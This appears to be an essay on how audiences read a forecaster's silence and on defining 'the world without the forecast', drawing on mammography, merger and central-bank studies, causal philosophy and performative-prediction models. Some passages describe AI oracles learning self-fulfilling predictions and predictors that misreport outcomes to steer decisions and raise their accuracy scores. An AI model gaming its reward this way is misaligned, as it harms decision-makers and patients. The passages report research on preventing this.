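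The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked X-ray. All 20 who used the aid had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy patients. Between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases in those sets were therefore cancers. In the new set, one in three were. An unmarked X-ray was still better news than an average one, because half of all the patients had cancer, but it deserved less confidence than the readers had learned to give it.

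Alberdi and colleagues deliberately did not warn the readers that the aid would miss so many tumours. Only ten of the 20 answered the questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. These four interpreted the aid's silence as though its earlier miss rate still applied, and a Bayesian with the same experience would also have been too reassured by it.

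Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which missing marks could lead to a missed cancer. A reader may search the X-ray less carefully when the aid has marked nothing. Or she may see the abnormality but decide it is harmless, because she assumes the aid would have marked anything serious. They note that relying on missing marks may be rational. The aid placed an average of about two marks on each case, many of them false alarms, so the rarer unmarked X-ray could be more informative than a marked one.

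Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, and this weakens the comparison. Six of the 19 readers without the aid were breast clinicians, compared with one of the 20 who used it, though the two groups had similar experience and qualifications overall. The set also contained far more cancers, and far more failures by the aid, than readers meet in ordinary screening, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how many tumours readers miss in practice.

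The effect of such an aid also depends on the reader's skill. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that it helped readers who were less skilled at telling cancers from healthy cases but hindered those who were more skilled. Averaging over all readers can hide both effects, which may be why the earlier trial found none.

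### Mergers without news

Investors have money at stake and plenty of practice, so they should be harder to mislead. In *No News is News*, Giglio and Shue (2013) examined more than 5,000 mergers between 1970 and 2010 to see whether investors respond correctly when time passes without a result. After two companies announce a merger, they usually take several months to a year to complete or abandon it, and in the meantime investors can buy shares in the company being taken over.

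How long a merger has been pending is informative because mergers don't finish at an even rate. Giglio and Shue calculated the hazard rate of completion, which is the probability that a merger still pending at the start of a week will be completed during it. This rate starts near zero, peaks around the 25th week and falls back to about zero after a year. The rate at which companies abandon mergers hardly changes. Investors who have heard nothing by week 40 should be less hopeful than they were at week 25.

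If share prices already reflected this pattern, nobody could use it to predict returns. Suppose a share will be worth £100 if the merger is completed this week and £90 if it isn't, and the chance of completion is 4%. The correct price is £90.40, leaving aside interest and any payment for risk. If investors put the chance at only 3%, they pay £90.30 and gain 10p on average. If they overestimate the chance, they lose money on average. Returns that rise and fall with the hazard rate therefore suggest that investors expect it to vary less than it does.

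Returns followed this pattern. In mergers paid for in cash, the target company's shareholders earned about 0.2% a week at first and more than 0.4% a week around week 25, after which returns dropped sharply. Giglio and Shue inferred investors' beliefs from these returns. The implied beliefs followed the true hazard rate but varied about 25% less, which means investors reacted to the absence of news, but not quite enough.

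The 25% figure comes from a model in which the risk of holding the shares stays constant over time. If the risk were greatest around week 25, investors would demand higher returns then, and no one would have made a mistake. Giglio and Shue checked several measures of risk, and none varied significantly over the life of a merger. How easily investors could trade the shares changed mostly in the first two weeks, too early to explain the pattern.

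Some sophisticated investors may have understood the silence but been unable to profit much from it, which would help explain why their trading did not remove the error. Giglio and Shue found that the excess returns were larger for small and thinly traded companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Realistic trading costs brought the profits close to zero, although buying in the high-hazard weeks still did significantly better than buying in the low-hazard ones.

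The silence in this setting comes from a process that takes time, not from someone withholding a forecast. So unlike receivers in the number game, investors don't have to guess anyone's motives. Their mistake more likely comes from inattention, since a week without news is less vivid than a news story. Giglio and Shue also cite Bagnoli, Kross and Watts (2002), who found that share prices fall when companies report earnings late, a case closer to a missing forecast.

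### Central banks and companies that withheld forecasts

Real episodes are harder to interpret because the events that lead a forecaster to withhold a forecast usually affect the audience too. The Federal Reserve was due to publish its quarterly projections on 18 March 2020. Instead, it held an emergency meeting on 15 March, where it cut its interest rate by a percentage point to nearly zero, announced at least $700 billion of bond purchases, and dropped the projections. Jerome Powell, then its chairman, told reporters that the outlook was changing daily and depended on the spread of the coronavirus, which nobody could know. He said that writing down a forecast might have made communication less clear.

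American share prices fell by 12% the day after the Fed made an emergency rate cut on a Sunday without publishing its expected projections. Investors may have concluded from the missing projections that the Fed was very uncertain or very pessimistic, but they could have concluded the same from the emergency cut. They were also watching schools and businesses close, so it is not possible to tell how much of the fall, if any, the missing projections caused.

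Investors probably learned little from the absence of the Fed's projections in March 2020, because everyone already knew that the outlook was unusually uncertain. Although the Fed published no projections, its staff had prepared two scenarios for the economy, according to the minutes of that month's meeting, published in April. In one, activity began to recover in the second half of the year, and in the other there was a recession with little recovery until 2021. The Fed resumed its projections in June.

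In 2020 every policymaker's dot was missing for the same reason, so no one stood out the way Kevin Warsh did when his was missing in June 2026.

In its *Monetary Policy Report* of 16 April 2025, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios in place of its usual base forecast. In one, most of the new American tariffs were negotiated away, growth weakened for a time, and inflation stayed near the 2% target. In the other, a long trade war pushed Canada into a recession and took inflation above 3% in 2026. Tiff Macklem, the Bank's governor, explained that American trade policy was too unpredictable for a single forecast to be of much use.

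Readers still learned a good deal about how the Bank thought tariffs would affect the economy, but not which scenario it considered more likely. The Bank also stressed that many other scenarios were possible. Readers could take the missing probabilities as honest uncertainty about decisions made in Washington, though a more suspicious reader could wonder whether the Bank thought the recession more likely and did not want to say so.

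The market's reaction that day cannot show which reading prevailed, because the Bank also announced that it would leave its interest rate at 2.75%, when some investors had expected a cut. Isolating the effect of the missing forecast would require knowing how prices would have moved if the Bank had made the same decision and published an ordinary forecast. The Bank used scenarios again in July and returned to a base forecast in October.

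Many companies withdrew their earnings forecasts in the spring of 2025, citing uncertainty about trade. Delta Air Lines declined to confirm its forecast for the year on 9 April, and its shares rose by more than 20% that day. But the whole market rose sharply that afternoon after President Trump paused most of his new tariffs for 90 days, so Delta's gain is weak evidence of how investors reacted to its decision.

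General Motors is a rare case in which investors later learned what a missing forecast would have shown. On 29 April it told them not to rely on its profit forecast for 2025, because the forecast did not account for tariffs. Two days later it published a new one of $10 billion to $12.5 billion, down from $13.7 billion to $15.7 billion. Investors who had taken the withdrawal as bad news were right, but General Motors had also told them the reason for it, so they could have expected a lower figure from the tariffs alone.

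A withdrawn forecast is weaker evidence of trouble at any one company when many companies withdraw theirs together. Suppose that in a normal quarter 2% of healthy companies and 10% of troubled ones withdraw their forecasts. A withdrawal then multiplies the odds that a company is in trouble by five. If a tariff shock raises those rates to 20% and 30%, a withdrawal multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A company that was in trouble for reasons unrelated to tariffs could therefore withdraw its forecast in April 2025 and attract less suspicion than usual.

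In mid-April, United Airlines took a middle course similar to the Bank of Canada's by publishing two profit forecasts for the year, one for a stable economy and one for a recession. Investors could weight the two by how likely they thought a recession was, which they could not do for a competitor that had withdrawn its forecast.

### How far audiences under-read silence

The experiments give better evidence than these episodes that silence changes what people do. They also suggest that people often update their beliefs less in response to silence than Bayes' rule requires. In the number game, many receivers failed to work out why the sender was silent. Merger investors may have given too little attention to weeks in which nothing happened. It is harder to say whether the headline readers of 2017 updated too little, because nobody knows how many false stories they thought the fact-checkers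 had caught.

People sometimes infer too much from a missing warning and sometimes too little. Some readers in the second headline experiment took a missing warning as confirmation that a headline was true, and film readers trusted unmarked X-rays more than the new set justified. In both cases, people had reason to think the source would normally flag a problem. Audiences may therefore infer too much when a forecaster with a good record and wide coverage publishes nothing, and barely notice when an obscure one publishes nothing.

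When people infer too little from a forecaster's silence, the outcome is closer to what it would be without a forecaster, but not the same. In the original bank example, silence was ten times as likely for a weak bank as for a sound one, so it raised the probability of weakness from 10% to 52.6%. Depositors who think silence is only three times as likely for a weak bank will put the probability at 25%. That increase is less than half what it should be, but their estimate is still two and a half times what it would be if nobody were forecasting.

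## Whether "the world without the forecast" is well defined

In the bank example, a depositor who never expected a report thinks there is a 10% chance that her bank is weak, while one who knows the forecaster's policy and hears nothing thinks the chance is 52.6%. If a bank's survival depends partly on what its depositors believe, its risk of failure differs between these two situations, so anyone asking what would have happened "without the forecast" has to say which one they mean.

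### Why the phrase has several meanings

The argument has five steps.

1. The effect of a forecast is the difference between two states of the world, one in which the audience receives it and one in which the audience does not.
2. Nobody can remove a forecast and leave nothing in its place. Either the forecaster says nothing, or it publishes something else, or it never existed.
3. Whatever happens instead leaves the audience with some belief about the outcome.
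4. These beliefs can differ, and people act on them, so the outcome can differ too.
5. "The world without the forecast" therefore describes several worlds, and the forecast has a different effect relative to each.

The fourth step is an empirical claim that is sometimes false. If nobody has heard of the forecaster, or if its silence is equally likely whatever the facts are, the probability may be the same in all the worlds without a forecast, and then the phrase "the world without the forecast" causes no problem.

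The second step sounds odd because we usually think of an absence as nothing at all. Suppose a climber survives because he does not fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) explains that his not falling can be understood as a description of what he did instead, which was cling to the rock. Similarly, "the forecaster did not publish" may describe a forecaster who locked her report in a drawer, lost it, or went on holiday before writing it.

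Philosophers who analyse causes in terms of what would have happened otherwise have struggled with this step. Lewis, in *Causation As Influence*, observes that "if C had not occurred" is unclear until we decide how different an event must be to no longer count as C. If we make the smallest change that removes C, we replace it with something almost identical. For example, if a forecaster gave a bank a 30% chance of failing, the smallest change is a forecast of 30.1%. Depositors would react to that in nearly the same way, so the original forecast would seem to have had no effect.

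Lewis thought that we avoid this trap by imagining C "completely and cleanly excised from history". *The Non-occurrence of Events* (2016) quotes the philosophers Paul and Hall, who wondered whether such an excision would leave behind "The Void". The paper proposes instead removing only the features of the event that matter in the context and otherwise staying as close to the facts as possible. On this proposal, if Suzy had not thrown a ball at a bottle, she would have been standing there with the ball in her hand, rather than replaced by empty space.

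This works well for Suzy but less well for a forecast. Staying close to the facts means removing only the forecast and keeping the forecaster, its publication policy and an audience that is waiting to hear from it and will interpret its silence. We could also remove the forecaster and the audience's expectations. Both are reasonable ways to imagine a world without the forecast, but depositors would have different beliefs in each.

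Lewis's remedy was to consider a range of alterations to C and record how the effect varies with them. For a forecast, we would list the outcome after every report the forecaster could have published and after every kind of silence. The reaction function already gives us most of that list, but we still have to choose two entries to compare before we can say by how many points the forecast changed the outcome.

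Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, shows how much a causal claim can depend on which alternative we pick. A railway switch has three settings: one sends the train down a broken track to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone chooses "local", and the passengers arrive slowly. That choice caused them to arrive if the alternative was the broken track. If the alternative was the express track, they would have arrived anyway, so the choice only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. In earlier work that Weber and De Bal quote, Schaffer describes causation as a relation between four things: a cause, its alternatives, an effect and the alternatives to that effect.

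Some philosophers reply that context affects only which causal statements are worth making, not whether they are true. We can leave that dispute open, because it concerns when the word "caused" applies. Whichever side is right, saying that a forecast lowered the risk of failure by five percentage points compares the risk with the forecast to the risk without it, so both are needed. Schaffer also admits that he has no general procedure for working out the intended alternative from a conversation, which is a good reason to state it.

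In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, researchers usually require each treatment to have only one version, or versions whose differences don't affect the outcome. The requirement also applies to the untreated group. In a drug trial, patients who don't get the new drug might get a placebo, an older drug or nothing, and "the effect of the drug" means something different in each case. There are also several ways to go without a forecast, and the differences between them often affect the outcome.

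### What could be removed

A forecast reaches its audience through a series of events, and we could remove any of them. If we remove the forecaster, nobody examines the bank or expects a report, so depositors keep their original estimate of 10%.

We could instead keep the forecaster but suppose that no one asked it about this bank. If regulators usually ask about the banks that worry them, depositors who know that no one asked would be mildly reassured.

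Perhaps someone did ask, but a power cut prevented the computation from running. The forecaster then has nothing to hide, but depositors who cannot tell a power cut from a withheld answer will react as though it is hiding something.

If we remove only the publication, the forecaster still has the forecast but doesn't share it. Grunberg and Modigliani call this a private prediction. The forecaster can still act on it, for example by moving its own deposits to another bank, and other depositors may notice.

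Finally, the forecaster might publish a report that no depositor opens. Depositors would still know that the report exists, and under the original policy that knowledge lowers their estimate to 5.5%.

### Observed and imposed silence

To see how much these differences matter, we need a rule that connects depositors' beliefs to the bank's fate. Suppose that a bank's probability of failure is

0.5 × (1 if the bank is weak, 0 if it is sound) + 0.5 × (depositors' probability that it is weak).

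A weak bank that everyone trusts fails half the time, and so does a sound bank that everyone thinks is weak. The table applies this rule to four situations in which depositors see no forecast. Under the original policy, the forecaster publishes nothing about 5% of sound banks and 50% of weak ones. The table assumes that removing the forecaster changes nothing else.

| Situation | Depositors' belief in weakness | Failure of a sound bank | Failure of a weak bank | Average failure |
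|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecaster exists | 10% | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| A chance device hides the report, and depositors know it | 10% | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Someone else suppresses the report on a bank picked at random, and depositors think the forecaster chose silence | 52.6% | 26.3% | 76.3% | 31.3% |
| The forecaster chose silence | 52.6% | 26.3% | 76.3% | 52.6% |

Depositors are equally frightened in the last two rows, so a sound bank faces the same risk in both, and so does a weak one. The averages differ because a bank picked at random has a 10% chance of being weak, while more than half of the banks the forecaster chooses to stay silent about are weak.

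Statisticians distinguish observing that something happened from making it happen, and write do(x) for setting a variable to x from outside. Here P(failure | silence), the failure rate among banks where we observe silence, is 52.6%. P(failure | do(silence)), the rate when we impose silence on a bank and depositors misread it, is 31.3%. With no forecaster, the rate would be 10%. Half of the 42.6-point gap between 52.6% and 10% comes from depositors' fear, which the silence causes. The other half arises because the banks the forecaster keeps quiet about are weaker, and they would be just as weak if it had spoken.

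But do(silence) still does not determine a single probability of failure. Suppose a fault on the forecaster's website hides the report on one sound bank. If depositors believe the forecaster withheld it, the bank fails with probability 26.3%. If they hear about the fault and know it struck at random, the probability is 5%. We therefore have to specify what depositors know about the intervention as well as what it does. Its scale also matters, because it affects what depositors believe. If the fault hid all 1,000 reports, they would soon suspect a technical problem, since normally only 95 are missing.

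When the forecaster publishes "sound", depositors no longer believe the bank might be weak, and its probability of failure falls to zero. This is a drop of 5 percentage points relative to a world with no forecaster, 2.8 points relative to an unopened report, and 26.3 points relative to chosen silence. A report of "weak" makes the failure of a weak bank certain, which adds 45 points to the risk relative to no forecaster but only 23.7 relative to chosen silence. Changing the baseline from no forecaster to chosen silence therefore makes the measured effect of the reassuring report about five times as large and that of the warning about half as large.

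The choice of comparison can even reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose the forecaster makes an unexpected exception for one bank and publishes a 30% probability that it is weak, and depositors believe it. This raises the risk of failure by 10 points compared with having no forecaster, when depositors would have believed 10%, but lowers it by 11.3 points compared with chosen silence, when they would have believed 52.6%. *Causation and contrast classes* treats causation as relative to a set of alternatives, and holds that it is well defined only when all the alternatives to the cause would have led to the contrasting effect, or none would. The published forecast fails that test if the alternatives include both an absent forecaster and a silent one.

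These effects on individual banks cancel out in total. With no forecaster, 100 of the 1,000 banks fail on average. With the forecaster and its original policy, all 50 weak banks it identifies fail, as do about 50 of the 95 it is silent about, again making 100. The total is unchanged because depositors' beliefs still average 10% and the risk of failure rises linearly with those beliefs. If depositors ran only when their fear passed some threshold, the totals could differ.

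### Baselines hidden in formal models

Many formal models of performative prediction start from a probability that the forecast then alters, and the modeller does not say how anyone would observe that starting point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, supposes that an event has a true probability p, and that an expert who publishes the forecast p̂ changes it to

αp̂ + (1 − α)p.

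The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the outcome follows the forecast. The baseline p is an input to the formula, and it could mean either the probability with no expert or the probability with an expert who stays silent.

The reaction function for the bank in the opening example was 0.2 + 0.6p̂, where p̂ is the published probability of failure. In Chan's form this is 0.6p̂ + 0.4 × 0.5, so α is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.5. But the same reaction function is compatible with a bank that would have failed with probability 0.3 without a forecast. Chan's formula rules that out by assuming that a forecast equal to the baseline does not change the probability. It follows that a self-consistent forecast never has any effect unless α is 1, but whether it has an effect is what someone measuring its influence would want to find out.

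The difficulty is easier to see in Chan's other model, of elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The more extreme the forecast, the closer the probability of victory moves to 0.5. If p is 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.644, but publishing 0.5 leaves it at 0.9. Chan counts any forecast other than p as manipulation. That definition covers the forecast of 0.5, which changes nothing, but not the forecast of 0.9, which lowers the probability by more than 25 percentage points. Chan concedes in the conclusion that the matter is murkier than the definition allows, and that if every forecast changes p, "the expert has no choice but to manipulate the world".

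*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast without assuming a baseline. It uses P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the outcome Y when someone sets the published forecast to F. But F has to be a probability distribution, and silence is not one, so P(Y | do(F)) is undefined when no forecast is published.

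A model's "baseline" figure sometimes describes something other than the world without the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a "baseline" mortality of 90%, which extra care would reduce to 20%. The 90% is these patients' mortality without extra care. It would also be their mortality without the predictor only if the hospital then gave none of them extra care. If doctors used their own judgment and gave extra care to half of them, 55% would die.

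### Is it enough to choose a baseline and say so?

A definition largely solves this problem. A researcher can state that "without the forecast" means "with no forecaster" and calculate the 5 points. The effect is well defined once we specify the alternative, including what the audience knows, just as the train switch has a definite effect once we name the other setting.

Defining the baseline does not, however, provide data on it. Suppose a researcher adopts the baseline with no forecaster but has data only from a country where the forecaster operates. She compares banks that have reports, of which 5.5% fail, with banks that have none, of which 52.6% fail. She knows that the forecaster is silent more often about weak banks, so she restricts the comparison to sound ones. None of the sound banks with reports fail, and 26.3% of those without reports do. Although this corrects perfectly for the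 banks' condition, the effect she finds is still more than five times the one she defined, because she is using banks about which the forecaster was silent to stand in for banks with no forecaster.

She could look for a country that has no forecaster, or ask the forecaster to withhold some reports at random and tell depositors it is doing so. If she can do neither, she should report 26.3 points as the effect relative to the forecaster choosing not to publish, or estimate what depositors would have believed and explain how.

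A definition also has to fit the question. A depositor who blames the forecaster for staying silent about a sound bank wants to know what difference a report would have made. A legislator deciding whether to pay for a forecasting service wants to know how banks would fare if the service did not exist. The two could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about how much a report matters, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

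We can't use custom to decide what the world without the forecast looks like. Some philosophers think that causal claims compare what happened with a default state, the normal course of events. But when a forecaster publishes every quarter, the normal course of events includes a forecast. Until June 2026, for example, readers of the Fed's dot plot expected a dot from every serving policymaker. From that custom, they could infer that a missing dot was unusual, but not what to put in its place.

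### Forecasts conditional on what people do

A more ambitious reply is that forecasters can avoid the problem altogether by predicting what will happen if people act in a certain way, without predicting how they will act. Boeken and colleagues call this a conditional forecast and give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's climate projections for different pollution scenarios.

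They illustrate the advantage with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. No single forecast can be correct, for the same reason as in the earlier bank-rescue example. But the forecaster can publish "many infections without distancing, few with it". The policymakers then impose distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct.

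The forecast survives its own publication because it affects infections only through the choice about distancing. Once we know what policymakers did, the forecast tells us nothing more about the number of infections. In symbols, where A is the action,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome with this property forecast-invariant. They prove that if we know only which variables affect which others, the action must separate the forecast from the outcome in this way for us to be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists. It does so, for example, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

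The bank example satisfies this condition if we treat depositors' belief as the action. If depositors think a sound bank has a 52.6% chance of being weak, it fails with probability 26.3%, whether their belief came from the forecaster's silence, a mistaken report or a rumour. The forecaster could therefore publish the bank's risk of failure for each level of belief without working out what depositors would have believed had there been no forecast.

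Real banks are more complicated. A report may also alarm the other banks that lend to this one, so the forecaster would have to condition on the lenders' behaviour as well as the depositors', or miss part of the forecast's effect. And if some depositors have heard from employees that the bank is weak, large withdrawals will be partly a sign of weakness and partly a cause of failure, and the forecaster would have to separate the two.

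Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, recommend conditional forecasts because ordinary ones are ambiguous. When an employment office labels a worker "high risk", one caseworker may take this to mean that she will stay unemployed unless someone helps her, and put her on a training course. Another may take it to mean that she will stay unemployed whatever anyone does, and give the place to someone else. Forecasting her prospects both with and without the course removes the ambiguity. Zezulka and Genin also argue that such forecasts let officials who disagree about whom to help use the same figures.

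These are strong reasons to publish conditional forecasts, and we can check the forecasts' accuracy without considering a world without them. But they can still change which action people take, and measuring that influence requires a comparison with a world without them.

They can also change it for the worse. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Option A actually succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time. She pays the forecaster according to its accuracy, measured by the squared error of its forecast for the option she takes. If it reports both figures honestly, she takes A, and its expected error is 0.25. If it reports B's figure honestly but claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes B, so the false claim about A is never tested.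 The expected error falls to about 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict, but her chance of success drops from 50% to 25%.

Hudson finds the same incentive in intensive care. If 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it, deaths are easier to predict without it, so a predictor that maximises its accuracy score does best by claiming that extra care would make matters worse. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive when a decision-maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the option with the best forecast. Hudson proposes having two or more predictors compete, with each one's gain in score being another's loss. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision, because making the result more predictable helps its rivals as much as itself.

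Honest conditional forecasts also influence decisions, and that is usually why people ask for them. Suppose the forecaster reports both options truthfully and the decision-maker takes A. The forecast has raised her chance of success by 25 percentage points if she would otherwise have taken B, by 12.5 points if she would have tossed a coin, and by nothing if she would have taken A anyway. What she would have done depends on what replaces the forecast. If her adviser normally speaks up whenever A is the better option, she may interpret silence as a recommendation of B. If she has no adviser, she may never have thought of B.

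## First baseline: no forecaster exists

In the first baseline, nobody has ever forecast the fate of the banks, so depositors can't infer anything from the absence of a forecast. The earlier figure of 10% for average failure in this world was based on the assumption that removing the forecaster changes nothing else, which is often false.

A world with no forecaster is probably the first comparison that comes to mind, because it resembles what economists call fundamentals, the part of a market outcome that does not come from people's expectations about each other's expectations.

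### Fundamentals and sunspots

*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) defines an economy's fundamentals as its endowments (what people own to begin with), preferences and production possibilities. A variable that affects any of these is intrinsic, and any other variable is extrinsic. A drought is intrinsic because it shrinks the harvest. Economists call extrinsic variables sunspots. *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007) explains that the name is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain the business cycle by the cycle of spots on the sun.

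Sunspots can affect an economy because people in it have to predict what the others will do. If enough people treat a random event as a signal, each of them has a reason to act on it. Cass and Shell proved that in their simple economy sunspots have no effect if people agree on how likely they are and can all insure against them. Sunspots can have an effect if some people are born too late to buy the insurance, and they always do if people disagree about the probabilities.

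Shell applies the idea to bank runs. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the same bank can survive or collapse depending on what its depositors expect of each other. Depositors who don't need their money leave it in the bank if they expect others to wait, but withdraw it if they expect a run. Peck and Shell later showed that a sunspot can trigger such a run even when depositors knew it was possible before they put their money in.

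A forecaster's silence could be a trigger of this kind. Suppose silence is equally likely for every bank, but depositors have come to treat it as a cue to withdraw. Without the forecaster, they might react to a rumour or a newspaper headline instead. A bank that is vulnerable to runs therefore has no single probability of failure in a world without the forecaster, unless we also specify what would set off a run there.

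### McCallum's minimal state variable solution

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts their information allows. Many models with this assumption have several solutions, so economists need a way to choose one. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, defends a rule he proposed in 1983. Under this rule, the solution may depend only on a minimal set of state variables, which are past values or outside influences that help determine the present. A set is minimal if removing any variable would leave no solution that works for all permitted values of the model's parameters. If more than one solution qualifies, we choose the one that remains minimal in special cases, such as when a past value drops out of the model's equations.

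McCallum's example is a model of money and prices. When people expect higher inflation, they want to hold less money, which pushes prices up. Suppose the central bank makes the money supply grow by 2% in every period, whatever inflation has been. Past inflation then doesn't appear in the model's equations, and it can affect present inflation only if people arbitrarily expect it to. In McCallum's solution, inflation is 2% apart from the effects of random shifts in the demand for money.

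But the model also has solutions in which past inflation matters. With the parameter value McCallum uses for illustration, people could expect any gap between inflation and 2% to grow by a quarter each period, and their reactions would make the gap grow at that rate. Inflation of 3% would become 3.25%, then about 3.56%, and after ten periods it would exceed 11%. Everyone's expectations would always be correct. McCallum calls this a bubble and the steady 2% the fundamentals solution. He treats the claim that real markets follow the fundamentals solution as a separate hypothesis that evidence could refute.

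Economists disagree about how much McCallum's rule achieves. *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that the rule closely resembles the usual practice of choosing a solution that does not explode, and that it fails to identify a unique bounded solution when that practice does. *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable* (McCallum 2003) defends his solution by arguing that people who keep correcting a slightly wrong way of forecasting would converge on it in any well-formulated linear model.

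Deleting everything that matters only because people expect it to matter would not be enough to calculate the world without the forecaster. The forecaster's silence would no longer trigger runs, but it would still be evidence.

### Why silence stays in the fundamental solution

Suppose an outcome y depends on an underlying cause x and on what the audience expects y to be:

y = x + cE[y|I].

Here I is everything the audience knows, E[y|I] is its best estimate of y given that information, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the estimate affects the outcome. The audience knows the formula, so its estimate of the left side must equal its estimate of the right side:

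E[y|I] = E[x|I] + cE[y|I], and therefore E[y|I] = E[x|I] / (1 − c).

Putting this back into the first equation gives

y = x + (c/(1 − c)) E[x|I].

This is the only solution. It contains no bubble or sunspot, but it does depend on I, which includes the forecaster's silence if the audience has noticed it. If silence is more likely when x is high, noticing it raises E[x|I] and therefore y. McCallum's rule gives no reason to delete the silence, because it affects y as evidence about x.

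The earlier rule for bank failures is a case of this formula, where c is 0.5 and x is 0.5 for a weak bank and 0 for a sound one. With no forecaster, E[x|I] is 0.05, so sound banks fail 5% of the time and weak banks 55%. After a chosen silence, E[x|I] is 0.263, and the rates are 26.3% and 76.3%. Both pairs match the rates found earlier, and both are fundamental solutions that differ only in what depositors know.

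To get the first pair, we have to specify that nobody in the baseline knows of a forecaster. McCallum also has to specify what people know, which in his example is the present and past values of prices, the money supply and the disturbance to the demand for money. He says that economists must identify fundamentals "on a model-specific basis" but rarely disagree about them. They might well disagree about the fundamentals in a market that is used to a forecaster, because people there know when the forecaster is silent, even though the silence doesn't change the bank's loans.

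Depositors worry about their banks even when nobody is forecasting, and their worry adds five percentage points to a weak bank's risk of failure, bringing it to 55%. Another possibility, treating x alone as the fundamental part, describes a world in which depositors' beliefs have no effect, so a weak bank fails 50% of the time and a sound one never does.

### People would find another forecaster

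If the forecaster did not exist, people who wanted a forecast would look for one elsewhere. This causes difficulties for a safety proposal about oracles. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may learn to choose self-fulfilling predictions. One remedy is to have it predict a world that its answer does not influence. In the original proposal, this is a world where its answer stays hidden, but *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, also considers an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist.

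They point out that people in that world would have a reason to build another oracle and ask it the same question. The first oracle would then have to predict the effect of the second one's answer. If the second oracle also imagined a world without itself, it would have to predict the effect of a third one's answer, and so on.

In the first bank example, the reaction function is 0.2 + 0.6p, and the failure probability without any forecast is 0.3. An oracle that predicts it will have no replacement outputs 0.3. If it predicts a replacement that outputs 0.3, and predicts that depositors will react to that answer as they would to its own, it outputs 0.38. With a second replacement behind the first, it outputs about 0.43. The designers wanted an answer about a world without forecasts, but as the chain grows longer, the answer approaches 0.5, the self-consistent forecast that would come true if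 published.

The same thing can happen when two companies already have oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast ignores its own answer but accounts for people seeing the other's. In the bank example, the only mutually consistent answers are 0.5 and 0.5. Imagining that one oracle is absent makes little difference while another is still giving forecasts.

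Designers could avoid all this by having the oracle predict a world where nobody can build one. But Hudson and Treutlein note that such a world is so different from ours that predictions about it would often be of little use. For example, a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but it would not produce good policies for delaying the most advanced AI. It is also unclear what else designers should remove from that world, since many existing systems make predictions, and people can cause self-fulfilling prophecies without technical help, as they do in asset bubbles.

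The designers would also have trouble training such an oracle. They can hide some of its answers at random and train it on what happens afterwards, but they can't arrange for a random share of questions to be settled in a world where oracles are impossible. Hudson and Treutlein trace many of these problems to the "vacuum" left by the missing oracle, and suggest imagining a simpler oracle in its place.

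Researchers can at least observe what happens when a human forecaster disappears. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 American brokerage firms closed research departments, and their analysts stopped covering more than 2,000 companies. The firms closed the departments because research had become unprofitable, not because of the covered companies' prospects. *Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) used these closures to study whether companies would make up for the lost coverage themselves.

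Companies with a history of publishing earnings forecasts published more of them, and within a quarter their shares were almost as easy to trade as before. Companies without such a history almost never started, and their shares remained harder to trade. Warren found in *Analyst Coverage and Managers' Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* that after their companies lost an analyst, managers issued more forecasts, but these replacements were less accurate, which limited the recovery.

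So what people would know without this forecaster depends on who else is ready to forecast. The closures also differ from the first baseline because most of the affected companies still had other analysts, and investors were used to having one more. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing a forecaster, which may differ from the effect of never having had one.

### The research a forecaster displaces

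A known forecaster can also discourage other people from doing research. If depositors expect a reliable public report on their bank, they have less reason to pay for a private one. Economists call this crowding out. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) explains that the overall effect on welfare is unclear because people also save the cost of the research.

The losses can nevertheless be large enough to leave a market worse informed. *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) shows in a model that a central bank that reveals more can make investors worse at predicting its decisions, because they gather less information of their own. This can happen even if the central bank's information is more precise than theirs.

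Goldstein and Sapra raise a similar concern about stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. If publishing the results leads traders to gather less information, bank supervisors learn less from market prices. Goldstein and Sapra still think publication is beneficial on balance.

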